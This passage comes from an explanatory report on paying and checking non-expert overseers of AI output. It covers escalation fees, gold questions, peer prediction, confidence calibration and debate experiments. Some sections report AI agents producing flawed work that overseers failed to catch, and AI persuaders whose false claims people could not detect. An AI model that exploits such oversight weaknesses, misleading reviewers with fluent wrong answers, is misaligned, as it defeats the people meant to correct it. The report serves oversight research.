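Raising all the payments in proportion would give overseers more reason to make an effort without changing the threshold for escalating. For example, a right answer might be worth $50 to the organiser, and escalating to a pharmacist $37.50 after the fee. If studying makes the overseer 90% accurate, their answer is worth $45 on average, or $7.50 more than escalating. But an overseer who earns 10 cents for a correct verdict and 7.5 cents for escalating gains only 1.5 cents on average by studying. They would gain as much from studying as the organiser does if they earned $12.50 for a correct verdict and nothing for escalating, and paid a $37.50 fine for an error, but few people would accept those terms.

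### What economists have found about referrals

There is little research on incentive design in work with AI, according to *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025). But economists have studied *gatekeepers*, such as family doctors, who decide which cases reach a specialist. *Health Service Gatekeepers* (Malcomson, 2003) models a doctor who knows how much a patient would benefit from treatment but has only a rough idea of its cost. Extra effort may reveal the true cost. The health service sees the final bill but not the effort or the benefit, so the most it can do is pay the doctor less when a referral proves expensive. Patients can ask for a second opinion, and the doctor loses pay if that opinion overturns the decision.

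Suppose treatment would benefit a patient by $10,000 and has a 70% chance of costing $6,000 and a 30% chance of costing $16,000. The average cost is $9,000, so the doctor should refer the patient for treatment unless they learn more. Finding out the true cost first is worth $1,800, because 30% of the time it avoids spending $6,000 more than the treatment is worth. But a doctor who pays for treatment out of a fixed budget would save the whole $16,000 in those cases, so to them the information is worth $4,800. They investigate too much because they ignore the benefit that the patient loses.

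If the chance of the higher cost is 50%, the average cost is $11,000 and the doctor should refuse the referral unless they learn more. Investigating is worth $2,000, since treatment may turn out to be cheap. But the doctor already receives full pay for refusing, and a referral can only reduce that pay, so they have no reason to investigate. Malcomson proves this for every contract under which a referral never pays more than a refusal.

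An overseer who must pay for each escalation faces similar incentives. If they are inclined to approve an AI agent's command, the charge gives them no reason to look for a hidden fault that would justify escalating. If they are inclined to escalate, they may spend too long looking for a reason to decide the case themselves. These distortions should be smaller in AI oversight if overseers also earn money for accuracy, whereas Malcomson's doctor earns nothing for a patient's recovery.

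Britain tried a version of this contract from 1991 to 1999, when some family doctors received a budget and paid for many of their referrals out of it. According to Malcomson, most of the evidence suggests that these doctors referred fewer patients than others did. The lower rate fits the model, but it does not show how many of the missing referrals would have been worthwhile.

The results also depend on when the doctor decides whether to investigate. If the doctor must decide before learning anything about the patient, a contract with just two levels of pay can produce the right amount of investigation, at least when effort is all or nothing. An organiser might imitate this by having overseers open an answer's cited sources before they see the answer.

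A target for the escalation rate would be simpler, but an overseer can meet a 20% target by escalating any 20 items out of 100. *Gatekeepers and Referrals in Services* (Shumsky and Pinker, 2003) considers gatekeepers who know their own ability and the difficulty of each case better than their employer does. In their model, bonuses based only on referral rates do not always lead to the best result, and the employer may also need to pay for the number of customers served.

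People who may refer cases also tend to pass on the costliest ones. *Information acquisition, referral, and organization* (Grassi and Ma, 2016) models two experts who receive the same fee for every client. The first handles easy cases more cheaply, and the second handles complicated ones more cheaply. The first expert keeps clients who look easy and refers those who look costly. This is partly desirable, since the second expert handles complicated cases more cheaply, but the first ignores some of the savings that better sorting would bring. The second expert cannot refer clients to the first, who would refuse them because the second would pass on only the costliest.

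If overseers earn a flat fee per item, they will want to escalate the slow items. Some of these are too hard for them, but others are just long, such as a forty-page contract. Grassi and Ma's remedy is to make the referring expert bear the receiving expert's costs. This leads to efficient referrals, but it gives the receiving expert no reason to keep costs down. In AI oversight, a specialist who bills the overseer by the hour might work slowly.

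Reputation can encourage referral if the person who refers a case gets credit for the result. *Strategic Referrals Among Experts* (Chen, Jungbauer and Satterthwaite, 2025) assumes that experts win more clients when more of their past cases ended well, including cases they referred. An expert who refers a case gives up today's treatment fee in return for more clients later. This incentive is usually too weak to produce all the worthwhile referrals, partly because another success barely moves the average of an expert with many recent cases. The paper also warns that AI may reduce referrals by making experts better at cases outside their speciality, though still worse than the right specialist. An organiser could apply the idea by crediting overseers for the final decision on each item, whoever made it. Ranking them by how many items they settle alone would discourage escalation.

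### Checking verdicts when the truth is expensive

To reward accuracy, the organiser needs something to compare a verdict with. The main options detect different kinds of behaviour:

| Check | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Gold questions | Guessing, blind trust in the model, skipping easy items | Whether a skip on a hard item followed an honest attempt |
| Expert audits of answered items | Wrong verdicts on ordinary work | Needless deferrals |
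| Expert audits of deferred items | Deferrals on items the overseer could have settled | Wrong verdicts |
| Agreement with peers | Random guessing | Shortcuts that everyone uses |

Gold questions work only if overseers cannot recognise them. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that gold questions should look like ordinary items and have answers that are certain. In an experiment with 90 people who compared AI responses, some gold questions were ordinary-looking pairs with a clear winner, and others contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option". People who passed the ordinary-looking questions were more accurate on the rest of the work than people who failed them, and this gap was larger than the gap for the questions with instructions.

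For its gold questions, the team used the pairs on which a reward model was most certain. These pairs are probably easy, so they reveal little about deferrals on hard items. The same paper shows that annotators who would pass a test comfortably have a reason to cut their effort until they only just pass. Extra gold questions therefore help less than ordinary statistics would suggest. Going from 25 to 100 questions reduces the variance in who gets the bonus by only slightly more than half.

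An expert audit of ordinary items avoids the problem of recognition, but can take a lot of expert time. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models an annotator who judges a share η of pairs carefully and flips a coin on the rest. The chance that the annotator and an expert agree is (1 + c × η)/2, where c is larger when the better response is more obvious. If 95% of careful people would choose the same response, a fully careful annotator agrees with the expert 90.5% of the time, and one who flips a coin on a fifth of the pairs agrees 82.4% of the time. If only 60% would, the figures are 52% and 51.6%, which are hard to tell apart in an audit.

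In three of the four datasets the team examined, an expert would have to check about 100 to 500 items per annotator, even under optimistic assumptions. An organiser who can afford that every week might as well hire the expert to do the labelling. Showing annotators some pairs twice is cheaper and can catch people who guess at random, because they often contradict themselves. It would not catch an overseer who always presses "unsure" or always trusts the model, because either habit produces consistent answers.

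Audits are more practical when each item has one right answer. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, worked out how often an organiser needs to check. Their main example is students who grade each other's essays, with teaching assistants as the experts. The organiser pays for agreement with the expert on checked items and a constant amount on the others. The minimum share of items to check is

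cost of careful work / (expected reward for careful work − expected reward for the best shortcut),

with both rewards measured on checked items.

Suppose 60% of a model's outputs are right. Careful overseers judge 90% of outputs correctly at a cost of 6 cents each, while approving everything is free and is right 60% of the time. If a checked verdict earns $1 when it matches the expert's, careful work earns 30 cents more per checked item. The organiser must check at least 6/30, or 20%, of the items for these extra earnings to cover the 6-cent cost.

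As the model improves, approving everything becomes a better shortcut. If the model is right 98% of the time and a careful overseer 99%, checking 20% of the items is enough to discourage this only if the reward rises from $1 to $30. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who use the term "human-AI contracting paradox" for the sharp rise in the pay needed to keep people vigilant as AI becomes more reliable. Gold questions with planted mistakes can reduce the problem, because an overseer who approves everything will fail them.

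### Paying people to agree with each other

*Peer prediction* avoids the need for an expert by paying people according to how their answers compare with those of others. It works if careful people agree more often than careless ones. Gao and colleagues show that it can fail when everyone can see the same easy clue. For example, students could all grade an essay by its length, and overseers could all trust the model. If a payment rule uses only people's reports, and its designer doesn't know in advance how their judgements are related, it can't guarantee that careful work pays best.

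Adding peer payments to expert checks can increase the number of checks needed. In the example where 60% of outputs are right, suppose an unchecked verdict earns $1 if it matches a colleague's. Overseers who all approve everything always agree, so they earn $1 on every unchecked item. The organiser would have to check half the items before the group earned more by working carefully, and two-thirds before one overseer earned more by working carefully while the others approved everything. Checking 20% was enough when pay for unchecked items was constant.

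*Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found a more favourable result in simulations of 50 workers whose pay depended on their rank. When workers made 60% of full effort, a simple agreement score motivated them as well as expert checks on more than 60% of tasks would have. However, the simulated workers reported honestly what they saw, and less effort only added random noise to their answers. Overseers who blindly trust a model make matching errors instead, which makes Gao and colleagues' warning more relevant to AI oversight.

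Overseers might also take the same shortcut and ask a chatbot for the verdict. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the organiser ask a chatbot too, and group the items by its answers. Within each group, a worker gains a point if their answer matches a colleague's on the same item, and loses one if it matches the colleague's answer on a different item. Two people who copy the chatbot agree just as often on different items as on the same one, so they score about zero. Careful people agree more often on the same item, so they score above zero.

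This method can identify people who copy or guess on some items. It is less reliable against someone who forms their own view and then mixes it with the chatbot's, and detecting that may require many expert checks. It also depends on the organiser's chatbot giving similar answers to the chatbot the workers used. Peer agreement doesn't help with lazy deferral either, because people who defer on everything always agree with each other.

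### Auditing deferred cases

Auditing deferrals can restore the incentive to study. In the first example, an overseer for whom study costs 0.2 earns 0.7 by studying and 0.75 by abstaining without studying. Suppose the organiser audits one deferral in ten and withholds the fee if the overseer could have settled the item with reasonable effort. Abstaining on such an item then pays 0.675 on average, less than the 0.7 from studying. Auditors will also make mistakes. If they wrongly withhold the fee in a fifth of the audits of justified deferrals, an honest deferral pays 0.735 on average, and the confidence threshold falls from 75% to 73.5%.

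If overseers escalate, the expert already sees every deferred item and can record how hard it was at little extra cost. If they abstain, an expert has to review the items separately to rate their difficulty. But how hard an item is for the expert is a poor guide to how hard it is for the overseer. A pharmacist knows at once that ibuprofen and warfarin are a risky combination, and an office manager could find this in the leaflet within five minutes. The pharmacist may see just as quickly that a dose is too high for someone with weak kidneys, but the office manager wouldn't know what to look up. A lawyer may find a forty-page contract hard to assess, even though anyone could check whether it contains an end date.

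The audit should also measure whether the overseer could have settled the item. One way is to give a sample of items to several other non-experts with a similar background, pay them for ten minutes on each, and compare their verdicts with the expert's. They should also have to point to the evidence they used, because they might all be right just by trusting the model. They should get about as much time as the overseer had, because an overseer with two minutes per item isn't being lazy when they escalate one that takes ten. In *Gatekeepers at work*, a study of a maternity unit, midwives referred more mothers to specialists when each midwife had more patients.

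A single deferral proves little, but a pattern of deferrals can suggest whether an overseer is trying. Suppose other non-experts could settle 60 out of 100 items, and an overseer defers on 40. If the overseer presses "unsure" without reading, about 24 of those deferrals will be on items that others could settle. If the overseer tries, the number might be 6. To make this comparison, the organiser needs to give the other non-experts some of the items the overseer answered, as well as those the overseer deferred on.

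## Do non-experts judging AI know when they are out of their depth?

An overseer who feels sure of a wrong verdict will keep it, no matter how much the organiser pays for escalating. Suppose Carla and Dan each judge 100 AI outputs, get 30 wrong, and escalate whenever they are less than 75% sure. Carla escalates 24 of her errors, while Dan escalates only 6 of his. Each also escalates 10 of their 70 correct verdicts.

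| | Carla | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| Items escalated | 34 | 16 |
| Errors that reach the expert | 24 | 6 |
| Errors among the items kept | 6 of 66 | 24 of 84 |

Dan's escalations barely help. Of the verdicts he keeps, 29% are wrong, compared with 30% if he could not escalate. If the pharmacist's fee and accuracy are the same as before, Carla's escalations gain the organiser $775 and Dan's gain $100. Carla and Dan, like Ana and Ben, are equally accurate and differ only in discrimination.

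Delegation experiments let people hand a decision to someone else, which tests whether they know their own limits. The main experiments on AI oversight did not offer this option, but they asked people how sure they were. Those answers give a rough idea of how many errors an escalation button could catch.

### Confidence before and after talking to a model

In the first of two studies by Recchia and colleagues, 192 online participants each answered four two-option questions: one on contract law, one on evidence law, one on medicine and one on the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They answered first alone, then again after questioning GPT-3.5, a language model, for about seven minutes per question. They knew that the model was usually right. It had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

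| | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Participants alone, all questions | 55% |
| Participants alone, when they reported more than a guess | 60% |
| Participants after talking to the model | 71% |
| Model alone | 75% |

Participants rated their confidence on a five-point scale from "I'm just guessing" to "I'm certain". If they had deferred whenever they chose "I'm just guessing", they would still have been wrong on about 40% of the remaining questions. So even before they saw anything from the model, their sense of knowing something was a poor guide to whether they were right.

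Talking to the model raised people's confidence in its answers, but by less when the answers were wrong. For someone who began at 50%, the average shift would raise their confidence in the model's answer to 82% when it was right and 69% when it was wrong. If they escalated whenever their confidence was below 75%, they would keep the right answer and escalate the wrong one. But many people were not close to the average. Each of the 192 participants had one question that the model got wrong, and only 72 ended up favouring the correct answer to it.

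Recchia and colleagues read those 72 conversations to see what had helped. In 20 of them, the model had switched to supporting the correct answer. In 40 others, the participant had noticed the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer from its replies to several questions, or both. Contradictions are a useful warning because someone who knows no law can still notice them, but a model can also be wrong without contradicting itself.

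Half the participants began by reading the model's arguments for both options. They moved less towards the model's answer than the others did, and they were more often right when it was wrong. However, their extra doubt was not significantly greater when the model was wrong than when it was right. Showing overseers both arguments might therefore lead them to escalate more often whether the model is right or wrong.

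This more sceptical group had the worse calibration score, even though its final accuracy was 73% and the other group's was 69%. Recchia and colleagues used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, so lower is better. The sceptical group scored 0.376 and the other group 0.329, probably because the other group confidently followed a model that was right 75% of the time. People can therefore improve their calibration score by trusting a good model, without noticing any of its mistakes.

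Recchia and colleagues also told half the participants that they could earn a £6 bonus. This had no significant effect on their accuracy, their trust in the model's answers or their calibration. The researchers gave each participant's conversations to the model as examples to imitate, and would pay the bonus if the model's accuracy on 72 similar questions rose by at least 10 percentage points. Nobody earned it, although one participant's conversations raised the model's accuracy from 75% to 84.9%. Because the bonus didn't depend on participants' own answers, someone who claimed to be 90% sure of a guess lost nothing, so the experiment is a weak test of whether paying people to report their confidence honestly works.

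An older experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022) is slightly more encouraging. People working with a model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed 399 of the answers, all to factual questions, and found that participants had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and otherwise accepted what the model told them. That strategy takes some self-knowledge, but it adds less as models come to know everything the overseer knows. The length of a conversation might still help an organiser find items an overseer is struggling with.

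### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and better pay in their second study. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks, at $17.50 per question. An early version of GPT-4 also answered each question and got 36 right. Participants gave a probability before seeing the model's answer, after reading it, and again after about 20 minutes of online research. Half of them also received a list of points to look up, written by the same model.

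People with the list got 73% of the questions right and people without it got 74%, so neither group beat the model's 75%. Across all 48 questions, the research multiplied the odds that people without the list gave to the correct answer by about 2.2, which would take someone from 60% to 77%. But on the 12 questions the model had got wrong, people became more confident in its wrong answer after doing the research. Recchia and colleagues show this rise in a chart and give no figure for it in the text. They do estimate that people's odds on the model's answer grew by about twice as large a factor when it was right as when it was wrong.

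Checking a wrong answer can make the error harder to catch. Suppose an overseer is 70% sure the answer is correct after reading it, and 80% sure after looking into it. If they escalate any answer they are less than 75% sure of, they would escalate this one after reading it but approve it after looking into it.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. One participant who was wrong explained: "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer". But a search that finds no problem is a reason to become a little more confident. Suppose an overseer knows that the model is right 75% of the time, and that their own search would expose a wrong answer 30% of the time and never cast doubt on a right one. If they find nothing, their confidence should rise to 81%. If they mistakenly think their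 search would expose 90% of wrong answers, it will rise to 97%. The harm comes from overrating the search, and these searches were probably weak. Experts who looked at the model's lists for the 12 questions it had got wrong thought only 39% of the suggested points were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

Another participant found a legal question hard to understand and wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". This person knew they were out of their depth, yet their confidence in the answer still went up. Someone can doubt their own ability to check an answer without doubting the answer. If a model is right 98% of the time, an overseer who can't follow its reasoning should still be 98% sure it is right. With a threshold of 75%, they would never escalate and would approve all its errors. It may help to ask overseers a second question, such as "Could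 you have told if this answer were wrong?", and to escalate some of the items where they say no.

The last 39 participants to join also earned $15 for each correct answer, and they too became more confident in wrong answers after research. This bonus was more closely tied to the task than the £6 one, but it still gave people no reason to report their confidence honestly. Someone who leaned towards the correct answer would earn the same $15 whether they reported 55% or 95% confidence. The researchers changed the instructions at the same time, so the effect of the money is hard to isolate.

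Recchia and colleagues also hired ten people who did the research without seeing the model's answers. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied far more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main study, and two others scored 50% and 58%. With only ten people, the wider spread could be chance, but seeing the model's answer first may pull the scores of both good and bad researchers towards the model's accuracy.

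### One adviser or two

People may find it easier to doubt an answer when someone argues against it. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. Half of the judges held mainstream scientific views about the disease and half were sceptical of those views. In *debate* sessions, two copies of the model GPT-4o argued opposite sides. In *consultancy* sessions, one copy argued for a randomly assigned side, so it was wrong about half the time.

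| | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 61.4% | 63.2% |
| Accuracy after | 60.0% | 70.1% |
| Rise in confidence when mainstream judges stayed wrong | 20.0 points | 9.9 points |
| Brier score | 0.335 | 0.231 |

Mainstream judges who began with a wrong verdict and kept it became 20 points more confident after hearing one adviser (in consultancy). Debate halved this rise, so even judges who heard the case against their verdict became more confident in it and would have been less likely to escalate than before. Both groups were overconfident, especially when they were more than 80% sure. The consultancy judges' stated confidence scored worse than saying "50%" every time, which gives a Brier score of 0.25 on the usual scale for a single verdict.

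The judges' initial confidence was a weak guide to whether they were right. Rahman and colleagues report how often judges in each band of initial confidence changed their answers, which makes it possible to calculate how often they were right before hearing any arguments. Judges who were at least 70% confident were right about 69% of the time, those between 40% and 70% about 55% of the time, and those below 40% about half the time. Sending every verdict below 70% confidence to an expert would therefore have removed the less reliable ones, but about three in ten of the remaining verdicts would have been wrong.

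After a debate, judges' initial confidence was no longer a useful guide to their accuracy. Those who began below 40% were right 76.7% of the time after the debate, and those who began above 70% were right 70.7% of the time. Organisers who use debates should therefore ask for confidence at the end. Every debate lasted three rounds, so the study can't show whether judges know when they have heard enough.

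Judges abandoned a correct verdict about half the time when their single adviser argued against it. The adviser was wrong half the time, which makes this a harsher test than most AI systems would pose. Overseers of a real system would meet fewer wrong arguments, but they might also be less wary of them.

### Do stronger models make doubt easier or harder?

These experiments used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which date from 2023 and 2024 and are far weaker than the models of late 2026. Their figures are therefore poor estimates of how often overseers would now be wrong, or how overconfident they would be. Someone who accepts everything a model says and is 95% sure of each answer is overconfident by 20 percentage points if the model is right 75% of the time, but underconfident by 3 points if it is right 98% of the time, even though they have learned nothing and catch no errors in either case.

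Stronger models probably contradict themselves less often, and contradictions were the clue that helped many of Recchia and colleagues' participants. But a stronger model might also be better at pointing out the weak steps in its own answer, if the organiser asks it to. The older experiments can't show which effect is larger, but some 2026 studies used newer models.

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, observed 20 professionals at a large technology company as they used an AI agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The participants had 30 minutes to build a statistical model that predicts which employees will leave. The data did not record who had left, so participants or the agent had to invent a stand-in. Unless someone intervened, the agent would build this stand-in from certain variables and then predict it from the same variables, which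 gives a meaningless accuracy of over 90%.

Fifteen participants ended up with a working model, and 11 of these models contained the flaw. None of those 11 participants noticed it, although four of them counted as experts in data science. Two participants had the agent, or several agents, check the work, but this did not expose the flaw. In a test of how well participants understood what they had made, experts averaged 51% and novices 22%, though three of the eight experts scored zero.

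Participants who trusted AI more at the start were also more confident in their finished work (a correlation of 0.68, where 1 is a perfect match), but their work was no better. If this holds for overseers, whether an item passes a confidence threshold would depend partly on how much its overseer trusts AI, and the most trusting overseers would escalate least.

Novices also overstated their own involvement. Ma and colleagues used a scale from 1, where the agent works alone, to 5, where the human is fully involved. On average, novices rated their involvement 1.08 points higher than the researchers did after watching them, and experts rated theirs 0.12 points lower. Seven of the 12 novices overstated their involvement and none understated it. However, participants had rated how they usually work, and this task was unusual for many of them, which may explain some of the gap. An organiser who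 wants to know whether an overseer has checked an answer should still look at a log of what the overseer opened and changed before relying on their word.

One designer in the study did recognise the problem, saying "I don't understand it and cannot really pick out issues". They gave their work the lowest possible confidence rating, and it scored only 38% for validity. This designer would have been a good candidate for an option to escalate. Ma and colleagues treat their results as a source of hypotheses, which is sensible because the study had 20 people and one task.

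Access to AI may also stop people from admitting they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. When the advice was available, people almost never suspended judgement, even if they hadn't asked for advice. They were right about a third as often as people without AI, but nearly twice as confident. Rewards for right answers and penalties for wrong ones made people with AI suspend judgement more often, but still far less often than people without it. This is better evidence on incentives than Recchia and colleagues' bonuses, because participants could decline to answer and were penalised for errors. Since the advice was wrong by design, the drop in accuracy is larger than one would expect in ordinary work.

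Overseers may have particular trouble doubting an AI that is trying to convince them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people discussed political issues with an AI or a human persuader. The AIs, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did. Their advantage over human persuaders was somewhat larger with people who knew less about the issue.

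People could hardly tell when a persuader was giving them false information, which is the more worrying result for escalation. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt that their partner had "lied or made things up". False claims were also as strongly associated as true ones with people feeling that they had learned a lot. If overseers judge their own understanding by that feeling, a fluent wrong answer will make them less likely to escalate.

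The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human message length and speed, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it. Organisers could try limiting the length of an AI's explanations, but a shorter explanation might leave out the step that contains the error. These experiments concerned political opinions, and the AI had instructions to persuade, so the effect may be weaker when a model is just answering a factual question.

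### Are the least skilled people the most overconfident?

The *Dunning-Kruger effect* is the finding that people who do worst on a test overestimate themselves the most. In Kruger and Dunning's original experiments (1999), which tested humour, grammar and logic, people in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but believed they were at the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning argued that people need the same skills to recognise a right answer as to produce one. If so, the overseers who most need to escalate would be the least likely to realise it.

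Critics replied that the same pattern can appear when everyone is equally bad at judging themselves. Suppose nobody has any idea how they did, and everyone guesses the 62nd percentile. The bottom quarter, whose true average is about the 12th, will overestimate themselves by 50 points. The top quarter, at about the 88th, will underestimate themselves by 26. Krueger and Mueller (2002) argued that a general tendency to feel above average, combined with regression to the mean, could explain most of the original results.

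Regression to the mean arises because a low score is partly bad luck. Suppose 100 overseers are each right 70% of the time, know this, and answer 20 gold questions. The quarter with the lowest scores will get about 57% right and seem overconfident by 13 points. The top quarter will get about 83% right and seem underconfident by the same amount. On 20 new gold questions, both groups will average about 70%, so neither will seem overconfident or underconfident.

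Later studies used methods that allow for these problems. Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020) compared 929 people's estimates of their own intelligence with their test scores and found little sign that less able people judged themselves less accurately. Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021) repeated the grammar and logic tests with several thousand people. They found that statistical artefacts did not fully explain the results, because low scorers were also somewhat worse at telling whether they had answered correctly.

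This last version, about single answers, is the one that matters for escalation, because overseers don't need to know how they rank against their colleagues. Someone who wrongly believes they are better than most people at checking medical answers can still escalate well if they recognise that the ones about drug interactions are too hard for them. Dan might know exactly how he ranks and still not know which 30 of his verdicts are wrong. The statistical objections don't resolve this problem, because they concern whether weak performers are worse than others at judging themselves, and Dan's inability to spot his errors is a problem even if everyone shares it.

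AI help may change this pattern. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024), people who used AI to answer questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, did better than people without AI but overestimated how well they had done. According to *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a review of this research, the gain was about 3 points and the overestimate about 4. Low scorers no longer misjudged themselves more than high scorers did, so the Dunning-Kruger effect disappeared. People who knew more about AI were more confident but judged their own performance less accurately.

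An organiser therefore can't assume that overconfident overseers are the ones with low scores or little experience of AI. The gold questions used to set each person's threshold should match the real work, including the AI's answer and its explanation. An organiser who uses gold questions to pick out the weaker overseers should measure their overconfidence on a different set. Otherwise, some of the measured overconfidence will just be bad luck on the first set.

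## What abstention and escalation designs have been tried on AI output?

A full test of deferral would let non-expert overseers abstain on AI answers they can't judge, pay them for using that option well, and send those answers to real experts. No known study does all three. The studies from 2025 and 2026 each do some of this, and in the most developed systems the judge that defers is an AI.

### Studies with an option to abstain

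*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a test with non-experts. Online workers checked 1,918 sentences written by Google's chatbot Gemini. Besides verdicts such as "accurate" and "inaccurate", they could choose "Can't confidently assess" or skip the sentence. However, the researchers asked them to avoid both options and, in their analysis, counted "Can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer. Paying people by this score would set the threshold for answering at zero, because even a wild guess is sometimes right.

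Jain and colleagues do not report how often workers chose the option. They had workers rate their confidence in each verdict but left these ratings out of the analysis. Workers earned an hourly wage, which one version of the experiment doubled for anyone who was right at least 80% of the time. This bonus did not significantly raise overall accuracy.

There are better figures for experts. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians marked AI answers to 3,800 medical questions as "correct", "incorrect" or, if they lacked the specific expertise to judge the answer, "abstain". The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. On the hardest questions, a quarter of the physicians abstained at least 41% of the time and another quarter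 less than 8% of the time, although all had the same instructions. The physicians also rated the difficulty themselves, and some may have rated a question as hard because they lacked the expertise to judge the answer. That would make the link between difficulty and abstention look stronger than it is.

This study also had a simple form of escalation. Two physicians rated most of the questions, and a tenth physician stepped in when their verdicts left any answer without a majority. The tenth physician settled 2,537 of the 2,770 answers left open in this way. But if one physician abstained and the other gave a verdict, that verdict counted as the majority, so an abstention did not by itself bring in anyone else. The tenth physician was also a peer with no special expertise in the question.

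Philipp and colleagues gave nine AI judges the same three options. Seven of them abstained on at most about 0.5% of answers, and two of the strongest never abstained. The other two, which abstained on 6.4% and 4.2% of answers, were small models that agreed least with the physicians. They abstained about as often on easy questions as on hard ones.

Other recent studies include only part of a deferral option. *JudgmentBench* (2026) let 51 lawyers skip legal tasks outside their expertise. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) asked people whether AI answers were "correct" or "incorrect" and recorded their confidence separately, as Recchia and colleagues did, but gave them no way to defer.

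In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people made eight decisions, each between two options, with the help of AI answers, half of which were wrong. Before each decision, they could follow links or search the web. Doing so resembles escalation because it takes time and brings in outside knowledge, but the same person still makes the decision.

People may intend to check AI output more often than they would in practice. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026), 56 unpaid participants, mostly computer science students, saw AI answers to questions about videos. After each answer, they said how they would handle a similar task. They chose to use the AI and verify its output 59% of the time, to reject its help 29% of the time and to delegate fully 12% of the time. Even when they gave the AI the highest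 trust rating, they chose to verify in 37 of 64 cases. But they never had to do the verifying, so choosing it took no extra effort.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes software from the company LangChain that lets a person approve, edit or reject each action by an AI agent. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people reviewed what an agent had already done and marked each action "Fine with it", "Not what I wanted" or "Not sure", so answering "Not sure" came too late to stop a purchase. Neither format passes the action to someone who knows more. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) studies a guard that does escalate an agent's riskier actions, but the reviewer who receives them gets tired.

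Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, recommend giving raters an "unsure" or "cannot judge" option, tracking how often they use it and not penalising them for it. They found that removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. They are mainly concerned with people who have no settled opinion, which an expert can't supply. For overseers who lack knowledge, not penalising abstention still leaves open how much to reward it.

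### Paying for another round of debate

An older experiment scored people on deciding when they knew enough. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked judges two-option questions about science fiction stories that only the advocates had read. As in the COVID-19 experiment, some sessions were debates between two advocates and others were consultancies with one. The advocates could quote short passages from the story. Most advocates were human, many of them experienced student debaters, and they stood in for a future AI skilled at argument. In other sessions, GPT-4 was the advocate.

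After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and then either stopped or bought another round. Their score was

log₂(p) − 0.05 × t,

where p is the final probability they gave to the correct answer and t is the number of extra rounds. The first term is the logarithmic scoring rule. A judge who gives the correct answer 90% scores −0.15, one who gives it 50% scores −1, and one who gives it 10% scores −3.32. An extra round costs about as much as the difference between giving the correct answer 93% and giving it 90%.

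Because of the charge, judges should stop when they expect to learn too little from another round. Suppose a judge is 80% sure, and another round is equally likely to raise this to 90% or lower it to 70%. The round would raise their expected score by 0.047 before the charge, which is slightly less than the charge, so they should stop. If the round could instead move them to 95% or 65%, it would raise their expected score by 0.11 before the charge, and they should continue. A judge who is more than 99.4% sure should always stop.

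Michael and colleagues ranked the judges by average score but paid them by the hour. This gave judges no financial reason to report honest probabilities or stop early, so the scoring rule relied on their pride in the ranking. There were only 19 participants, including six members of the research team, who were probably keener than most overseers.

| | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average score |
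|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

Debate between humans gave more accurate verdicts than consultancy and took fewer rounds. When GPT-4 argued instead of humans, the two formats did not differ significantly. Michael and colleagues think this is because GPT-4 argued badly, particularly for wrong answers. The GPT-4 result may therefore not apply to the much stronger models of late 2026.

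A judge who said "50%" and stopped at once would have scored −1, better than the average in three of the four rows, even though judges in those rows were right 74% to 80% of the time. A judge who always said "80%" and was right 80% of the time would average −0.72. The penalty for extra rounds explains at most 0.2 of the gap, and the rest comes from poor calibration. A judge who assigns only 1% probability to the right answer loses 6.6 points on that question.

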